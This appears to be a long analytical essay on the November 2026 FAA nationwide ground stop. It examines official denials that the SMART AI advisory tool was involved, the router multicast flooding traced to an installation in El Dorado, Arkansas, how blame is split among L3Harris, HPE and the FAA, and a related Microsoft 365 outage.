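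On CNBC the next morning, Mullin said he wanted "to be very clear" that the FAA's problem came from 50-year-old equipment with copper wire that should have been fiber, and that this was a "completely separate issue" from what was happening at the other companies (Rosciglione, 2026, *Trump Goon Cornered on Spate of Major Outages*). He then repeated his contact's theory, but applied it only to the companies. Citing the Hannity interview alone as an admission that AI caused the ground stop leaves out this correction, which came less than a day later.

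On Wednesday, November 18, Mullin testified under oath to the House Homeland Security Committee that he was "98% confident" the outages had nothing to do with adversaries hacking American systems, according to Newsday's *Takeaways from Mullin's House testimony on cyber outages* (2026). He had given the same figure on Sunday, Monday and Tuesday. A real estimate would probably have changed a little as investigators learned more, so he seems to have used the number to mean "almost certain". He gave it mostly in answer to questions about hacking, and he never gave a figure for how likely it was that SMART had played a part.

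Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, testified beside him that the outages were separate and "associated with maintenance and technical changes". By then the administration was attributing the ground stop to newly installed routers that had flooded the FAA's network. This was much closer to Mullin's Friday night account of new equipment overwhelming an older system than to Duffy's first explanation, that old equipment had become overloaded.

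## On what grounds did the FAA and the developer deny a link?

Transportation Secretary Duffy, the FAA and ASI all denied that SMART caused the ground stop. Duffy and the FAA said SMART only offers advice and is separate from the systems controllers use to direct aircraft, while ASI gave no reason. Some officials said only that they had found no sign of a link, which is a weaker claim than Duffy's and needs different evidence.

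### ASI's statement

ASI was the first to deny a link, in a post on X on Friday, November 13. *Company Behind FAA’s New AI Tool Denies Link to Flight Chaos* (Gilmour, 2026) reported the post at 6:59 p.m., more than an hour before the FAA lifted the stop. The company wrote that the "current ground stop" was "not based on or a result of" SMART, any ASI product, or "our integration with FAA and ATC" (air traffic control). The government had not ruled SMART out by then. When a reporter raised the timing of the rollout, Mullin had answered, "We're looking at that" (Tangermann, 2026, *Entire US Airspace Shut Down*).

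Later reports shortened the statement. The Associated Press story on ABC News kept the list of three things but replaced the words before it with "wasn't caused by". WPXI's *FAA says new SMART system was not cause of nationwide ground stop* (2026) did much the same. The short version is fair but omits two details.

ASI seems to have used the phrase "not based on" to deny both that its software had broken something and that the FAA had halted departures because SMART recommended it. Someone could reasonably wonder about the second possibility, since SMART advises the command center, which can order ground stops. The word "caused" could refer to either.

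The other is the word "current". ASI was writing during the emergency, before anyone had announced a cause. A reader who saw the shortened quotation on Monday, after a weekend of official explanations, could easily think the company had investigated and reached a conclusion.

On Friday afternoon, ASI could check its own software quickly, and it would probably have noticed if SMART had crashed or had started requesting far more data than usual. But it would not normally be able to see inside the telecommunications network, which L3Harris runs. ASI was therefore in a good position to say that its product was working normally, but less able to say what had or had not disrupted the network.

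### Duffy's answer

Duffy made the strongest denial at the White House briefing that evening. Schlappig (2026), in *Duffy And Mullin's FAA Ground Stop Press Conference*, reports that it began at around 8 p.m., with about 10 minutes of remarks followed by 20 minutes of questions. Asked whether SMART could have contributed, Duffy replied, "There's no possible way SMART would have impacted what happened," according to Ryan. This goes further than ASI's statement because it excludes any effect, whereas a company could deny that the ground stop was "a result of" its product and still accept that the product had made a bad situation slightly worse.

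The first of his two reasons was that SMART only makes recommendations. This is a good argument against one popular version of the theory, in which bad advice from the AI made the system fail. Tangermann warned that a "hallucinating AI model" could cause a disaster by misleading a controller, which is a fair worry about AI in air traffic control generally. But on November 13, radar data and radio contact came and went at 17 centers, regardless of which routes the aircraft were flying. Bad advice from SMART could crowd the airspace or delay flights, but it could not interrupt those connections.

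Duffy's second reason was that SMART has no connection to ERAM or STARS. If so, a fault in SMART could not have corrupted the flight data in those systems or frozen controllers' screens. But the failure was mainly in the network that carries data and voice communications between facilities. Bot Mutiny's *The FAA Grounded Every US Flight Days After Expanding an AI Tool* (2026) quotes Duffy as saying that evening that switches and routers "got overloaded with data". SMART might send data over the same network as ERAM and STARS even if it has no link to them. To support "no possible way", Duffy also needed to show that SMART could not have added to the overload.

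Duffy may well have had a good answer to this. He replied briefly at a press conference, and only Ryan's paraphrase of the reasoning is available, so it is hard to tell how carefully Duffy chose the words "not connected".

### What Bedford and the FAA added

On Saturday, the top officials at the Transportation Department and the FAA, including FAA Administrator Bedford, repeated that there was no indication of a link, according to the Associated Press. Mullin had taken the same position on Friday, and it is more cautious than Duffy's "no possible way".

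News Made Clear's *FAA says SMART AI system did not cause US flight ground stop* (2026) reports that the FAA denied a link on the ground that SMART "does not feed information into the air traffic control system". News Made Clear uses AI to write its articles, and people do not review all of them, so the exact wording may not be the FAA's. The substance agrees with the agency's own description of SMART.

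The denials also tended to become firmer as news outlets repeated them. Ryan's Friday night article had a headline saying the FAA had ruled SMART out, but Ryan attributed the denial to Duffy and wrote that the underlying cause was still under investigation. By Monday morning, WPXI was reporting simply that the FAA said SMART "was not the cause". Someone who saw only the headlines could have thought that investigators had examined SMART and cleared it.

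### "No evidence" and "no possible way"

Mullin said on Friday that there was "no indication" of a link, but the strength of that statement as evidence depends on how thoroughly anyone had looked for one.

Duffy's statement that there was "no possible way" is a claim about how engineers built the system. If true, it was true before the outage, and investigators can check it without knowing what went wrong. Similarly, an electrician can rule out a lamp next door as the cause of an overloaded circuit without finding the actual cause, because the two houses have separate wiring. Duffy could in principle have been sure about SMART while knowing very little about what caused the outage.

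*What caused the FAA ground stop?* (Boggs, 2026) reports that Schlappig complained that Duffy and Mullin could not keep their story straight at the briefing, and that by Saturday morning Duffy had moved from blaming old equipment to blaming a faulty router during routine maintenance. A denial that depended on knowing the cause would look less credible after such a change, but the argument from SMART's design does not depend on the cause. It still holds if the description of the design is accurate and covers every route by which SMART could have had an effect.

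Duffy's claim of "no possible way" is also easier to refute than the narrower claim that SMART did not cause the outage. A single shared cable would disprove the first claim, even if SMART had sent almost nothing over it that day, but it would not disprove the second.

### What "not connected" can mean

SMART cannot be completely isolated from the FAA's systems because it needs their data. The agency's fact sheet, as quoted by America 2.0, describes a platform that "works alongside existing FAA systems", and ASI's statement refers to an "integration" with the FAA and air traffic control. The 200 data streams include flight paths and traffic volumes. Some of this information probably comes from the same radar reports that ERAM and STARS use, even if it passes through several other computers before reaching SMART.

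So "not connected" must mean something narrower, and there are at least three possibilities:

- SMART cannot send anything to ERAM or STARS. It may receive their data, but it has no means of changing what a controller sees. The FAA's statement that SMART does not feed information into the control system fits this reading.
- SMART does not exchange data with ERAM or STARS directly in either direction. It gets copies from some other server, so even a badly behaved request from SMART would reach only that server.
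- SMART shares no lines, routers or other network equipment with the control systems. Nothing it did could then slow their traffic.

If the failure was in the network, only the last of these would fully justify "no possible way", and neither Duffy's answer nor the FAA's reported position includes it. The houses in the electrician's example have separate wiring, but they may still share a power cable in the street.

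A tool that only reads data can still slow a network, because each request and reply uses some of the network's capacity. If SMART's data traveled over the same lines as radar and voice signals, a sudden increase could in theory have delayed them. Network engineers have ordinary ways to prevent this, such as giving radar and voice priority, limiting how much data an outside system can request, or serving outside systems from a separate copy of the data. It would be surprising if the FAA had done none of these things. Still, the public denials do not describe the arrangement, so an outsider cannot tell which of the three meanings is correct.

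America 2.0 identified this gap on the afternoon of the outage. Its list of findings that would make the SMART theory more credible included evidence that the tool's cloud connection and the failed communications used the same network or vendor link, and that the SMART rollout had changed that link. The second condition is as important as the first because many systems probably share parts of the FAA's network, and sharing it is not enough to make a system the cause of a failure.

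The FAA could answer most of these questions with a network diagram and traffic records from November 13. The diagram would show which lines and routers SMART's data passes through. If it showed any overlap, the records would show how much data SMART was moving when the trouble began. The agency might reasonably not want to publish a detailed diagram, since an attacker could use it, but it could show the diagram to outside investigators in confidence.

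### Interested parties and outside confirmation

By the end of Saturday, ASI, Duffy and Bedford had all denied a link, but the FAA had not published a root cause. The FAA was still investigating on Monday, when News Made Clear summarized the agency's position. Bot Mutiny still described the root cause as unproven in a version updated on Tuesday, November 17.

Everyone who issued a denial had something to lose if SMART turned out to be responsible. ASI had an $875 million contract, Bedford had led the project, and Duffy had announced the nationwide expansion earlier that week, as Gilmour points out.

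Such interests make a denial less informative, because the same people would probably have issued one whether or not the tool was responsible. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a company in ASI's position would quickly deny responsibility 95 percent of the time if its product had nothing to do with a failure, and 70 percent of the time if its product was to blame, perhaps because the company did not yet know. If someone had put the chance that the product was responsible at 10 percent, the denial should lower it to about 7.6 percent.

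None of this is a reason to think that the denials are false. The people with a stake in SMART are also the people who know how it works, and both honest and dishonest engineers at ASI would have denied a link. A false denial would also have been risky, because the technicians who restored the network or L3Harris could have contradicted it. Once the FAA began to focus on a router that L3Harris had been installing, the contractor had a strong motive to produce any records showing that SMART had flooded the network.

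The denials need support from someone who would have been equally willing to report the opposite. The White House set up a "tiger team", a group of specialists assembled for an urgent problem, to prevent another nationwide stop. Its members include officials from the FAA, the Transportation Department, the Defense Department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, according to CBS News' *White House "tiger team" formed to prevent another nationwide ground stop*. The last two have no obvious stake in SMART, so their involvement helps somewhat. But the team belongs to the same administration that bought the tool, and two of the four organizations had already denied that the tool was involved.

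On October 13, a month before the outage, House Democrats asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to examine SMART. The request covered safety, training and reliability. Such an audit might usefully describe how SMART connects to other FAA systems, but it would not necessarily investigate the ground stop.

A week after the outage, The Intercept's *Sean Duffy's FAA Fiasco* (2026) said the country was still waiting for answers about the ground stop. No independent body appears to have publicly confirmed the denials since then. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transportation accidents independently of the FAA, and the Transportation Department's inspector general could both do so. America 2.0 named both on the first afternoon as bodies whose findings could settle the question.

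## What caused the outage?

According to the FAA and Duffy, the outage began when a device that an L3Harris technician was installing at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas, sent out thousands of connection messages. The messages spread through the FAA's telecommunications network until older equipment could not keep up. L3Harris has not named the site in its statements, but it agrees that a flood of messages overwhelmed the network. The three disagree about why the flood started and who was at fault, and in early December the FAA still called its finding preliminary.

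### How the explanation changed

The FAA first called the problem a "temporary telecommunications outage", which described only the symptom. That evening, Duffy said old switches and routers had been overloaded, but his explanation was still incomplete because it didn't identify what produced the extra data.

Duffy said on Saturday, November 14, that early findings pointed to L3Harris's work at a remote site (Berger and Rose, *FAA blames Friday's ground stop on 'equipment issue' during telecoms network upgrade*, 2026). On Sunday he told ABC's "This Week" that the site was El Dorado, where crews were replacing copper wire with fiber optic cable. He said that when they turned on the router there, a system in Amarillo, Texas, that L3Harris had replaced about three weeks earlier also began to flood the network (WKJC, *Senate Democrats demand briefings about FAA ground stop amid $50B budget ask*,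 2026).

The best public evidence for this explanation is that the network became stable after L3Harris blocked traffic from El Dorado and from Amarillo, a radar site. This sequence comes from the FAA's account, as summarized in Airways Magazine's *Duffy Points to Arkansas Router Error in FAA Ground Stop*. An unrelated fault would be unlikely to clear up at the same moment.

Investigators then took the El Dorado device and a piece of the older equipment to an L3Harris laboratory in Florida. FAA staff worked on the tests there, and Duffy asked the FBI to send agents to make sure nobody had attacked the network. By November 17 investigators had recreated the flood at El Dorado, though Duffy said the underlying cause was still unclear.

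Bedford had expected a root cause analysis that same week, but the next detailed explanation came from the contractor on the evening of November 30, hours before he was due to testify in Congress. L3Harris (2026) said in a press release that two types of router in the network were incompatible, and that a recent copper-to-fiber upgrade of one circuit had made the problem worse. The incompatibility triggered a "flooding" of messages.

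### The installation in El Dorado

Bedford gave the fullest account of the work to a House subcommittee on December 1, as reported in the Associated Press' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026). An L3Harris technician tried to install the device on October 21, failed, and suspended the work. The technician tried again on November 13, but a fault in the main fiber optic line, which the technician did not know about, made the connection too unstable for the device to configure itself. The technician "ultimately forced it through", Bedford said. This started a cascade of messages that spread from a backup copper line across the network.

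"Forced it through" could mean that the technician overrode an error message, manually entered settings that the device normally sets automatically, or kept restarting it until it connected. If the equipment gave a clear warning, the technician made a mistake or had poor instructions, but without one, a careful person could have done the same thing.

It is still unclear why the technician was doing this on a Friday afternoon. The Associated Press and ABC News give no reason in their reports on the two hearings. Probably nobody thought the job was risky. Bedford had called such replacements "ordinary course-of-business stuff", and he told the House that the FAA had already finished 3,700 copper-to-fiber conversions, with 1,500 to go. That is 71 percent, consistent with L3Harris's figure of more than 70 percent.

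This installation had already failed once, and the technician still did not understand why. A job that has gone well thousands of times can reasonably be done during the working day, but companies that run large networks often save uncertain changes for the middle of the night, when a failure affects fewer people. At 3 a.m., the same flood would have affected far fewer than 3,500 aircraft.

After an earlier router problem disrupted the network in November 2009, the FAA adopted procedures to protect it during design changes, according to WOND Radio's *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop* (2026). (Another report of the same testimony gives the year as 2010.) Bedford told lawmakers that he did not think those procedures had been effective.

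### Copper, fiber and time slots

Much of the FAA's network still uses time-division multiplexing (TDM), an older way of sharing a line. TDM equipment divides each second into thousands of time slots and gives every signal its own slots in a fixed rotation. A standard American TDM line carries 24 telephone calls and repeats the rotation 8,000 times a second. Call 1 gets the first slot in each round, call 2 gets the second, and so on. If nobody is speaking on call 2, its slots go out empty. The fixed rotation wastes capacity, but it also prevents any call from taking another's slots, however busy the line is.

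Newer networks send data in packets. Each packet carries an address, and a router sends it onward when there is room. Silent channels use no capacity, so the same line can carry more. But if too many packets arrive at once, they have to wait, and when the queue is full the router discards some. Engineers can reserve capacity for urgent packets, such as those carrying a controller's voice, but they have to set this up, whereas TDM reserves capacity automatically.

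The FAA is moving from copper to fiber because copper lines are getting hard to maintain; L3Harris calls them "increasingly unsupportable". Fiber carries far more data, and carriers mostly use it for packets. But many of the FAA's radios and radars still rely on TDM, so when a site moves to fiber, equipment has to convert the TDM signals to packets and back.

The El Dorado device, made by Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) subsidiary Juniper, had this job. In an interview for *CEO Antonio Neri Says HPE Circuit To Packet Device Worked ‘As Configured’* (Burke, 2026), HPE's chief executive, Antonio Neri, called it "a simple bridge" between the two kinds of network. Neri insists that it is not a router, although the FAA and Duffy call it one.

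### How flooding grows

A router normally sends a packet along one path to one address. Multicasting lets a device send one message to a whole group, for example when new equipment announces that it has joined the network. Neri said that the El Dorado device had multicasting switched on although the job did not require it. A week earlier, an unnamed source had told Burke (2026, *FAA Air Traffic Ground Stop Investigation*) that the feature should have been off because the device was communicating with 20-year-old routers.

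Copies of a message can multiply quickly. Suppose that, in a network far simpler than the FAA's, every router that receives a message passes it to three more. One message would become 3 copies at the first step, 243 at the fifth and 59,049 at the tenth.

A real network runs out of new routers long before that, so the copies start to reach routers that have already had the message. Routers usually have protections against this, such as dropping repeats or giving each message a counter that goes down at every step until the message expires. If those protections are missing, or if two types of router apply them differently, copies can travel in a circle and multiply on each lap. Duffy described the problem to senators on December 2 as a "loop of data", which fits this pattern. L3Harris's "incompatibility" would also fit if one type of router answered a message in a way that made the other send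 it again, but L3Harris has not said what the incompatibility was.

The FAA has given one figure for the size of the flood, about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, or 200 to 250 a second. Even a cheap modern router can forward many thousands of ordinary packets a second. Two things could explain why so few attempts did so much damage. First, the network may have copied each attempt as in the toy case, which would turn 200 a second into 48,600 a second at the fifth step. Second, connection attempts take more work to handle than ordinary packets, because a router typically has to examine each one with its main processor and perhaps reply. Some of the FAA's routers date from the early 2000s and have correspondingly slow processors.

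### From one circuit to 17 centers

The El Dorado radio site and the en route centers are on the same network, so the flood could disrupt a center without breaking its own lines, by overloading the routers between the center and its radars and radios. Overloaded routers delay or discard packets, including some that carry radar reports or pilots' voices. Bedford said the flood "showed up in our en route centers as communication and data instability".

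An overloaded router can also overload others. Routers regularly check that their neighbors are working. If one responds too slowly, the others may treat it as failed, reroute their traffic, and send more messages to announce the change. The routers that receive this traffic may then become overloaded, while the first one recovers and rejoins the network. This pattern is common in network failures. It would explain why trouble moved from center to center that afternoon, but investigators have not published the logs that would confirm it.

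The backup lines did not help much. Controllers reported intermittent signals on both primary and backup lines, according to the Associated Press. A backup line protects well against a construction crew cutting a cable, because the crew is unlikely to cut both lines, but it does little against a flood of messages that can travel along either one. In Bedford's account, the cascade began on a backup line.

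The FAA said the flood also destabilized TDM equipment, even though TDM keeps signals apart in reserved time slots. Those slots protect calls on the same line from one another, but they don't protect the processor that manages the equipment at the end of the line if thousands of requests reach it. Any TDM signals that crossed a packet network for part of their journey would also have lost the slots' protection on that part.

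The outage did not affect five of the 22 centers. Perhaps their data passed through fewer of the older routers, or L3Harris blocked the two sites before the flood reached those centers.

### Why the fault took hours to find

L3Harris needed several hours to find the source of the outage, according to CBS News' *During nationwide ground stop, L3Harris struggled to find location of system outage* (2026). Departures resumed less than five hours after the trouble began, so the search probably took up most of the ground stop.

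Floods are hard to trace because routers that pass on the messages can look much like the one that started them. A technician who checks an overloaded router will see it sending far too many messages and has to work backward to find the source. Having two sources made the tracing harder. If L3Harris had cut off only El Dorado and the flood had continued from Amarillo, the company could easily have concluded that El Dorado wasn't a source and restored it.

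L3Harris might have found the cause sooner by listing the work its technicians were doing that afternoon and starting with whatever had changed just before 3:30 p.m. The El Dorado device would have been on the list, since it began flooding the network not long after the technician turned it on. Whether anyone made such a list, and how long it was, is not public.

Duffy partly blamed poor monitoring for the delay. He told senators that L3Harris's technicians in Arkansas lacked adequate equipment to watch for problems, according to ABC News' *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed to prevent air traffic control* (2026). If so, the technician in El Dorado may have finished the job without any sign that radar displays were failing hundreds of miles away.

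### Old equipment or new?

New equipment triggered the failure of old equipment. On Monday, November 16, Duffy said on CNBC that the newly connected router in El Dorado "started to flood our network" and that the flood had hit Cisco equipment from 2001. Mullin had said much the same on Friday night.

It does not follow that the new device was defective. HPE says it performed exactly as L3Harris had configured it. The government has also said that L3Harris installed 68 similar devices without any problems, which suggests that the device alone is not enough to start a flood. (That count is hard to square with Amarillo. It may leave that site out, or cover only the time before November 13.)

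The equipment in Amarillo had run for about three weeks, apparently without trouble, and began to flood the network only when the El Dorado device came on. Amarillo has its own connection, so the broken fiber line in El Dorado cannot be the whole explanation. The two new devices, both with multicasting on, may have kept triggering each other through the older routers between them. That would also explain why 68 other installations caused no trouble, if none of them had produced the initial burst of messages.

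Bedford's testimony supports this explanation. *L3Harris Technologies* (Burke, 2026) reports that he told the House there was a "design flaw" that neither the FAA nor L3Harris had noticed until three elements coincided. His quoted remarks do not list the three, but the obvious candidates are the faulty fiber line, the unneeded multicasting and the older routers.

L3Harris has asked "the router manufacturer" for a software change, which is another clue to the cause. HPE says it is not that manufacturer. If HPE is right, the permanent fix is for the other type of router, not the new device. Cisco is the only other maker officials have named, and it has not commented. But a company rarely writes new software for equipment it stopped selling 20 years ago, so the fix may be for a more recent Cisco model or another company's router.

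It is still unclear how much the network's age contributed to the outage. Newer routers might well have handled the flood, but the old ones had worked for two decades, and a different setting on the new device might have kept them working.

### Who is to blame

L3Harris described the problem as an "incompatibility," a term that doesn't assign fault to anyone in particular, since two products can each work properly alone and fail together. The company stressed that it had spent years testing the equipment in the network. But L3Harris was also responsible for making the two products work together. It owns and runs the network, and it has a $1.7 billion contract, worth up to $3.5 billion, to upgrade the FAA's telecommunications.

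HPE blames the configuration, and therefore L3Harris. Burke writes that the L3Harris statement directly contradicts Neri. The companies do disagree about whether the device counts as a router, if L3Harris meant that device at all. L3Harris declined to tell Burke which device it meant. Both companies could be right on the main point, because a device can follow its settings exactly and still be incompatible with the equipment at the other end. Blame depends on whether L3Harris knew, or should have known, that this setting was dangerous in an old network. If HPE's documentation warned against it, L3Harris has a serious problem; otherwise, HPE shares some of the responsibility.

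Duffy blamed L3Harris most directly. "This was our vendor's error," he told the Senate Commerce Committee on December 2, at a hearing titled *Preventing the Next Ground Stop*. He said L3Harris had misconfigured the router and had not monitored the network properly. Duffy was the only witness, so L3Harris could not respond at the hearing.

The Associated Press noted that Duffy's explanation differed slightly from the one Bedford gave the day before, which centered on the flawed fiber line. The two accounts are compatible, since Bedford said the flaw stopped the device from configuring itself and also mentioned a "bad configuration". But the emphasis affects who gets blamed, because a wrong setting is L3Harris's mistake, while a hidden cable fault may be the responsibility of whichever company supplied the line and makes the technician look more unlucky than careless.

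The FAA has accepted part of the blame. Senator Tammy Duckworth, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, asked Duffy who had been supervising L3Harris. Duffy replied that the agency does oversee its contractors but "not to the level we should have", according to ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026). He said it had been hard to hire people with the necessary skills, but that this was not an excuse. Duckworth said contractors needed supervision "every step of the way".

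Supervision might have made a difference in El Dorado. In the 23 days after the failed attempt on October 21, an FAA engineer could have asked why it had failed and whether anyone had tested the fiber line. A basic line test would probably have found a fault serious enough to stop the device from configuring itself, unless the fault came and went.

Shortly after the hearing, the Transportation Department asked its inspector general to investigate L3Harris. Duffy wrote in his memo that an internal inquiry had found potential problems with the company's performance and "potential misrepresentations" about its testing, installation work, and monitoring and response. These are allegations so far. L3Harris said it welcomed the investigation and would cooperate fully, but disputed Duffy's claim that it had failed to hand over network test logs after the ground stop.

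An inspector general would have less at stake than L3Harris, HPE or Duffy. But according to ABC News, the request is about L3Harris's performance, and an investigation limited to that could miss the FAA's part in the failure.

### What the FAA has settled, and what it has fixed

The FAA has not adopted L3Harris's finding of a router incompatibility as its final conclusion. An FAA spokesperson declined to comment on the finding when it came out, according to *L3Harris Says It Has Identified Cause of Nationwide FAA Outage* (Ryan, 2026). The next day, Bedford described a bad installation as the preliminary root cause and said the analysis was still under evaluation. L3Harris said it had worked with the FAA to identify the cause, however, so the two may well be using much of the same evidence.

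The main interim fix is to keep multicasting switched off, which the FAA has done on the devices that started the flood and on more than 60 similar ones. On November 17, the FAA confirmed that it had stopped installing Juniper devices (Burke and Narcisi, 2026, *FAA Stops Installation of HPE Juniper Routers In Wake Of Ground Stop*). As of December 2, Airways Magazine had found no announcement that installations had resumed. L3Harris says it has taken immediate measures of its own, but it has not described them or said that it has received the software change it requested.

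Duffy told senators that "this particular incident will not happen again". He is probably right, because the same devices are unlikely to start the same flood with multicasting off. But the older routers are still in the network, and a flood from another source might overwhelm them in the same way. Bedford seemed to have this risk in mind when he said the FAA was now searching the network for other design flaws.

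L3Harris named no manufacturer in its statement, but officials, HPE and the trade press have named Juniper and Cisco. No one has disclosed the exact models and software versions of the two incompatible types, how they are incompatible, which company is to write the software change, or what that change will do. Engineers outside the investigation would need most of this information to judge whether L3Harris's explanation is correct.

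## Could SMART, or AI in another form, have contributed?

The flood of messages from El Dorado could have been one of several causes of the outage. Bedford told the House that three elements had to coincide, but he does not name them in his quoted remarks. SMART could have been one of them if it put bad data into the systems that controllers use, if its own traffic overloaded the network, or if the FAA made a risky change to the network to extend SMART. Each would have left different traces.

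### Bad data in the control systems

If SMART had sent bad flight data to ERAM or STARS, controllers would have seen the errors on their screens. Aircraft might have appeared with the wrong routes or no labels, or the software might have crashed. The radios would have kept working because they do not depend on either system.

On November 13, controllers near Chicago lost their radios too. America 2.0 quotes more of the recording that CNN reported. In it, the controller also said that approach control was at "ATC Zero", meaning it could provide no services, and had lost its "strips", which list each flight's details. Bad data could explain the loss of handoffs and strips but not of the radios, whereas a network fault explains all three.

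The theory can be true only if SMART happened to corrupt flight data while an unrelated fault was cutting off radio communication. In that case, some centers should have seen wrong information on their screens even when their connections were good, and blocking two sites in Arkansas and Texas would not have corrected it. Officials have described the signals as intermittent, not incorrect.

The FAA reportedly says that SMART feeds no information into the control system. A list of the systems that can send data to ERAM and STARS would confirm or refute this. If SMART were on the list, the error logs for that afternoon would show whether it had sent anything unusual.

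### Too much traffic on the network

Tangermann reported speculation that SMART brought down decades-old networking systems, which would have required a different mechanism. If SMART's data shared the network that carries radar and voice, a surge in that data could have slowed everything else on the network.

If SMART's traffic had overloaded the network, that traffic should have jumped shortly before 3:30 p.m. on Friday, or the network should have been under strain since the expansion on Tuesday. Disconnecting SMART should also have helped. But the flood that Bedford described consisted of connection attempts, according to The Straits Times' *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop* (2026). The network recovered when L3Harris blocked traffic from a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas, and a radar site in Amarillo, Texas. Blocking those sites would have done little to reduce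 SMART's traffic, because SMART runs in the cloud and its specialists work near Washington.

SMART could still have added a little to the load and made the network fail sooner. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a router can handle 100 units of work, its normal traffic takes 60, and SMART takes 5. The router could absorb a flood of 35 more units, or 40 without SMART, so SMART would determine whether it failed only if the flood added between 35 and 40. A flood that grows by copying itself is unlikely to stop in that narrow range. But with many routers under different loads, one or two might have been close to the limit. Traffic records from the overloaded routers, broken down by source, would show how large SMART's share was.

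The number of centers affected is weaker evidence about SMART's role than it might seem. The FAA had extended SMART to the airspace of all 22 en route centers and only 17 had trouble, so coverage by SMART was evidently not enough to disrupt a center. But all 22 were also on the network that the flood hit, so the five that escaped need explaining whether the cause was SMART or the flood. If the FAA had kept to its original plan of expanding SMART gradually, some centers would have been without it, and investigators could have checked whether those centers did better.

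The order in which the centers failed would be more useful. Failures that spread outward from Arkansas and Texas would fit the official account, but if they began around Washington, that would be a reason to look at SMART again. The pattern might not be clear, since network connections do not always match geography.

### A network change that came with the rollout

A rollout can break a network even if the new software works perfectly. To extend SMART, the FAA or a contractor might have opened a connection to the cloud, changed firewall rules or reconfigured routers, and any of these jobs can go wrong. This version of the theory is the hardest to dismiss because it could be true even though SMART only gives advice and, as Duffy pointed out, planners can reject a bad recommendation.

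The dates suggest that the faulty installation was not part of the SMART rollout, as it should have been if the rollout had contributed to the ground stop. The L3Harris technician first tried to install the El Dorado device on October 21, 20 days before the FAA announced the nationwide expansion. L3Harris had replaced the Amarillo equipment around the same time. SMART was already on trial in the Washington area by then, but a radio site in Arkansas would be an odd place to prepare for that trial. Both jobs fit the long-running program to replace copper lines with fiber, which had already covered thousands of connections.

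Someone may still have made a separate change for SMART elsewhere on the network, and that change may have been one of Bedford's three elements. The Amarillo equipment ran for about three weeks without apparent trouble, so something must have changed by November 13. SMART was expanded during those weeks, but the equipment ran normally for three more days and began to flood the network only when the El Dorado device came on. That device is enough to explain the change in Amarillo.

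L3Harris's log of network changes for that week would show whether anyone had altered a router or a connection for SMART. Investigators had also reproduced the flood in a laboratory by November 17. If their equipment had no connection to SMART and none of the changes made for it, the flood could happen without either. Public accounts of the test do not give these details.

America 2.0 listed findings that would change its rating of the SMART theory, and two of them apply here. The rating would rise if evidence showed that a configuration change had reached the centers' communications on or just before November 13. The El Dorado installation arguably meets that condition, though nothing ties it to SMART. The rating would fall if evidence showed a specific telecommunications fault, such as a failed router, "with no software involved". The official explanation only half meets that condition,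 because it names a particular device but blames the way L3Harris configured it. These were sensible tests to write in the first two hours, but they assumed that a software problem would point toward SMART and a hardware problem away from it, and the fault turned out to involve both, as a setting on a piece of network hardware.

### What the timing is worth

If notable changes come at random, at an average rate of *r* per day, the chance that at least one falls in the three days before an unrelated outage is 1 − e^(−3*r*). With 50 changes a year, that chance is about one in three. A lower rate would make the timing more surprising.

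If the FAA makes one newsworthy change a month, *r* is 12/365, or about 0.033, and the formula gives 9.4 percent. About one outage in ten would then follow such a change within three days by chance. At one change a week, *r* is 1/7 and the chance is about 35 percent. Both rates are illustrative, and the result depends heavily on which changes count as newsworthy.

People also chose the three-day window after the fact. Many would still have found the expansion suspicious if it had come six days before the outage. A seven-day window raises the chance of a coincidence to about 21 percent if changes happen once a month and about 63 percent if they happen once a week.

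These figures give a rough measure of how much the timing should change someone's mind. Suppose someone who has not looked at the calendar thinks there is a 2 percent chance that a newsworthy change from the last three days caused the outage. The calendar is certain to show a change if one caused the outage, but it will also show one 9.4 or 35 percent of the time if none did.

| Assumed rate of newsworthy changes | Chance of one in three days | Timing multiplies the odds by | A 2 percent suspicion becomes |
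|---|---|---|---|
| One a month | 9.4% | 10.6 | 18% |
| One a week | 35% | 2.9 | 5.5% |

An 18 percent chance would be a very good reason to investigate SMART, and even 5.5 percent would justify a check. In both cases, another cause would still be more likely, before counting any evidence about the routers.

By the same arithmetic, timing alone is even weaker evidence for the router explanation. If the FAA's 3,700 completed copper-to-fiber conversions took five years (an assumption), the average was two a day, and almost any outage would follow a conversion within three days, whatever its cause. The case against the El Dorado device is much stronger because the trouble began soon after the technician connected that particular device and ended once L3Harris had blocked its traffic and Amarillo's. Nobody has reported a similar before-and-after test of SMART.

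### The Microsoft outage of November 12

AI could also have contributed without SMART. In the week after the ground stop, several officials and security experts argued that organizations were breaking their own systems by rushing to install patches for software flaws that AI had found. The argument was persuasive largely because of a run of outages that had begun at Microsoft on Thursday, November 12, the day before the ground stop.

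The failure cut off email, Teams and other Microsoft 365 services for users in 74 countries. By most accounts it lasted nearly 24 hours, but more than 30 hours after starting its investigation, Microsoft still could not say when the problem would be fully resolved (Millward, 2026, *Microsoft 365 Outage*). On Friday Microsoft said the cause was "not related to cyber or AI / agents". It blamed a problem introduced by an earlier network capacity upgrade, which surfaced after a more recent network change (Windows Central, *Microsoft apologizes for outage affecting Outlook, Teams, and Microsoft 365*).

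*Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) describes the more specific explanation the company had by Sunday. In July, Microsoft had updated the gateway servers that connect users to its services. Under heavy load, a defect in the update left many tasks waiting for an internal lock that only one could hold at a time. The waiting tasks used up the server's processor and memory. Microsoft had tested the update under load, but mostly on weaker machines with fewer processor cores, and the problem is worse on machines with more cores.

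The defect had no noticeable effect for more than three months. Then, while nearly 14 percent of gateway capacity was out of service, Teams traffic moved onto the gateways that also handle email. When one server stopped responding, its traffic moved to the next, which failed in the same way. At the worst point, over 80 percent of the servers were unresponsive. When servers came back, the waiting traffic immediately overwhelmed them again.

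In its November 20 post-incident report, Microsoft (2026) listed three conditions that triggered the defect: planned maintenance had reduced capacity, Teams traffic had shifted, and North American use was at its peak. The company considered this combination normal and said it would not have caused any disruption without the defect.

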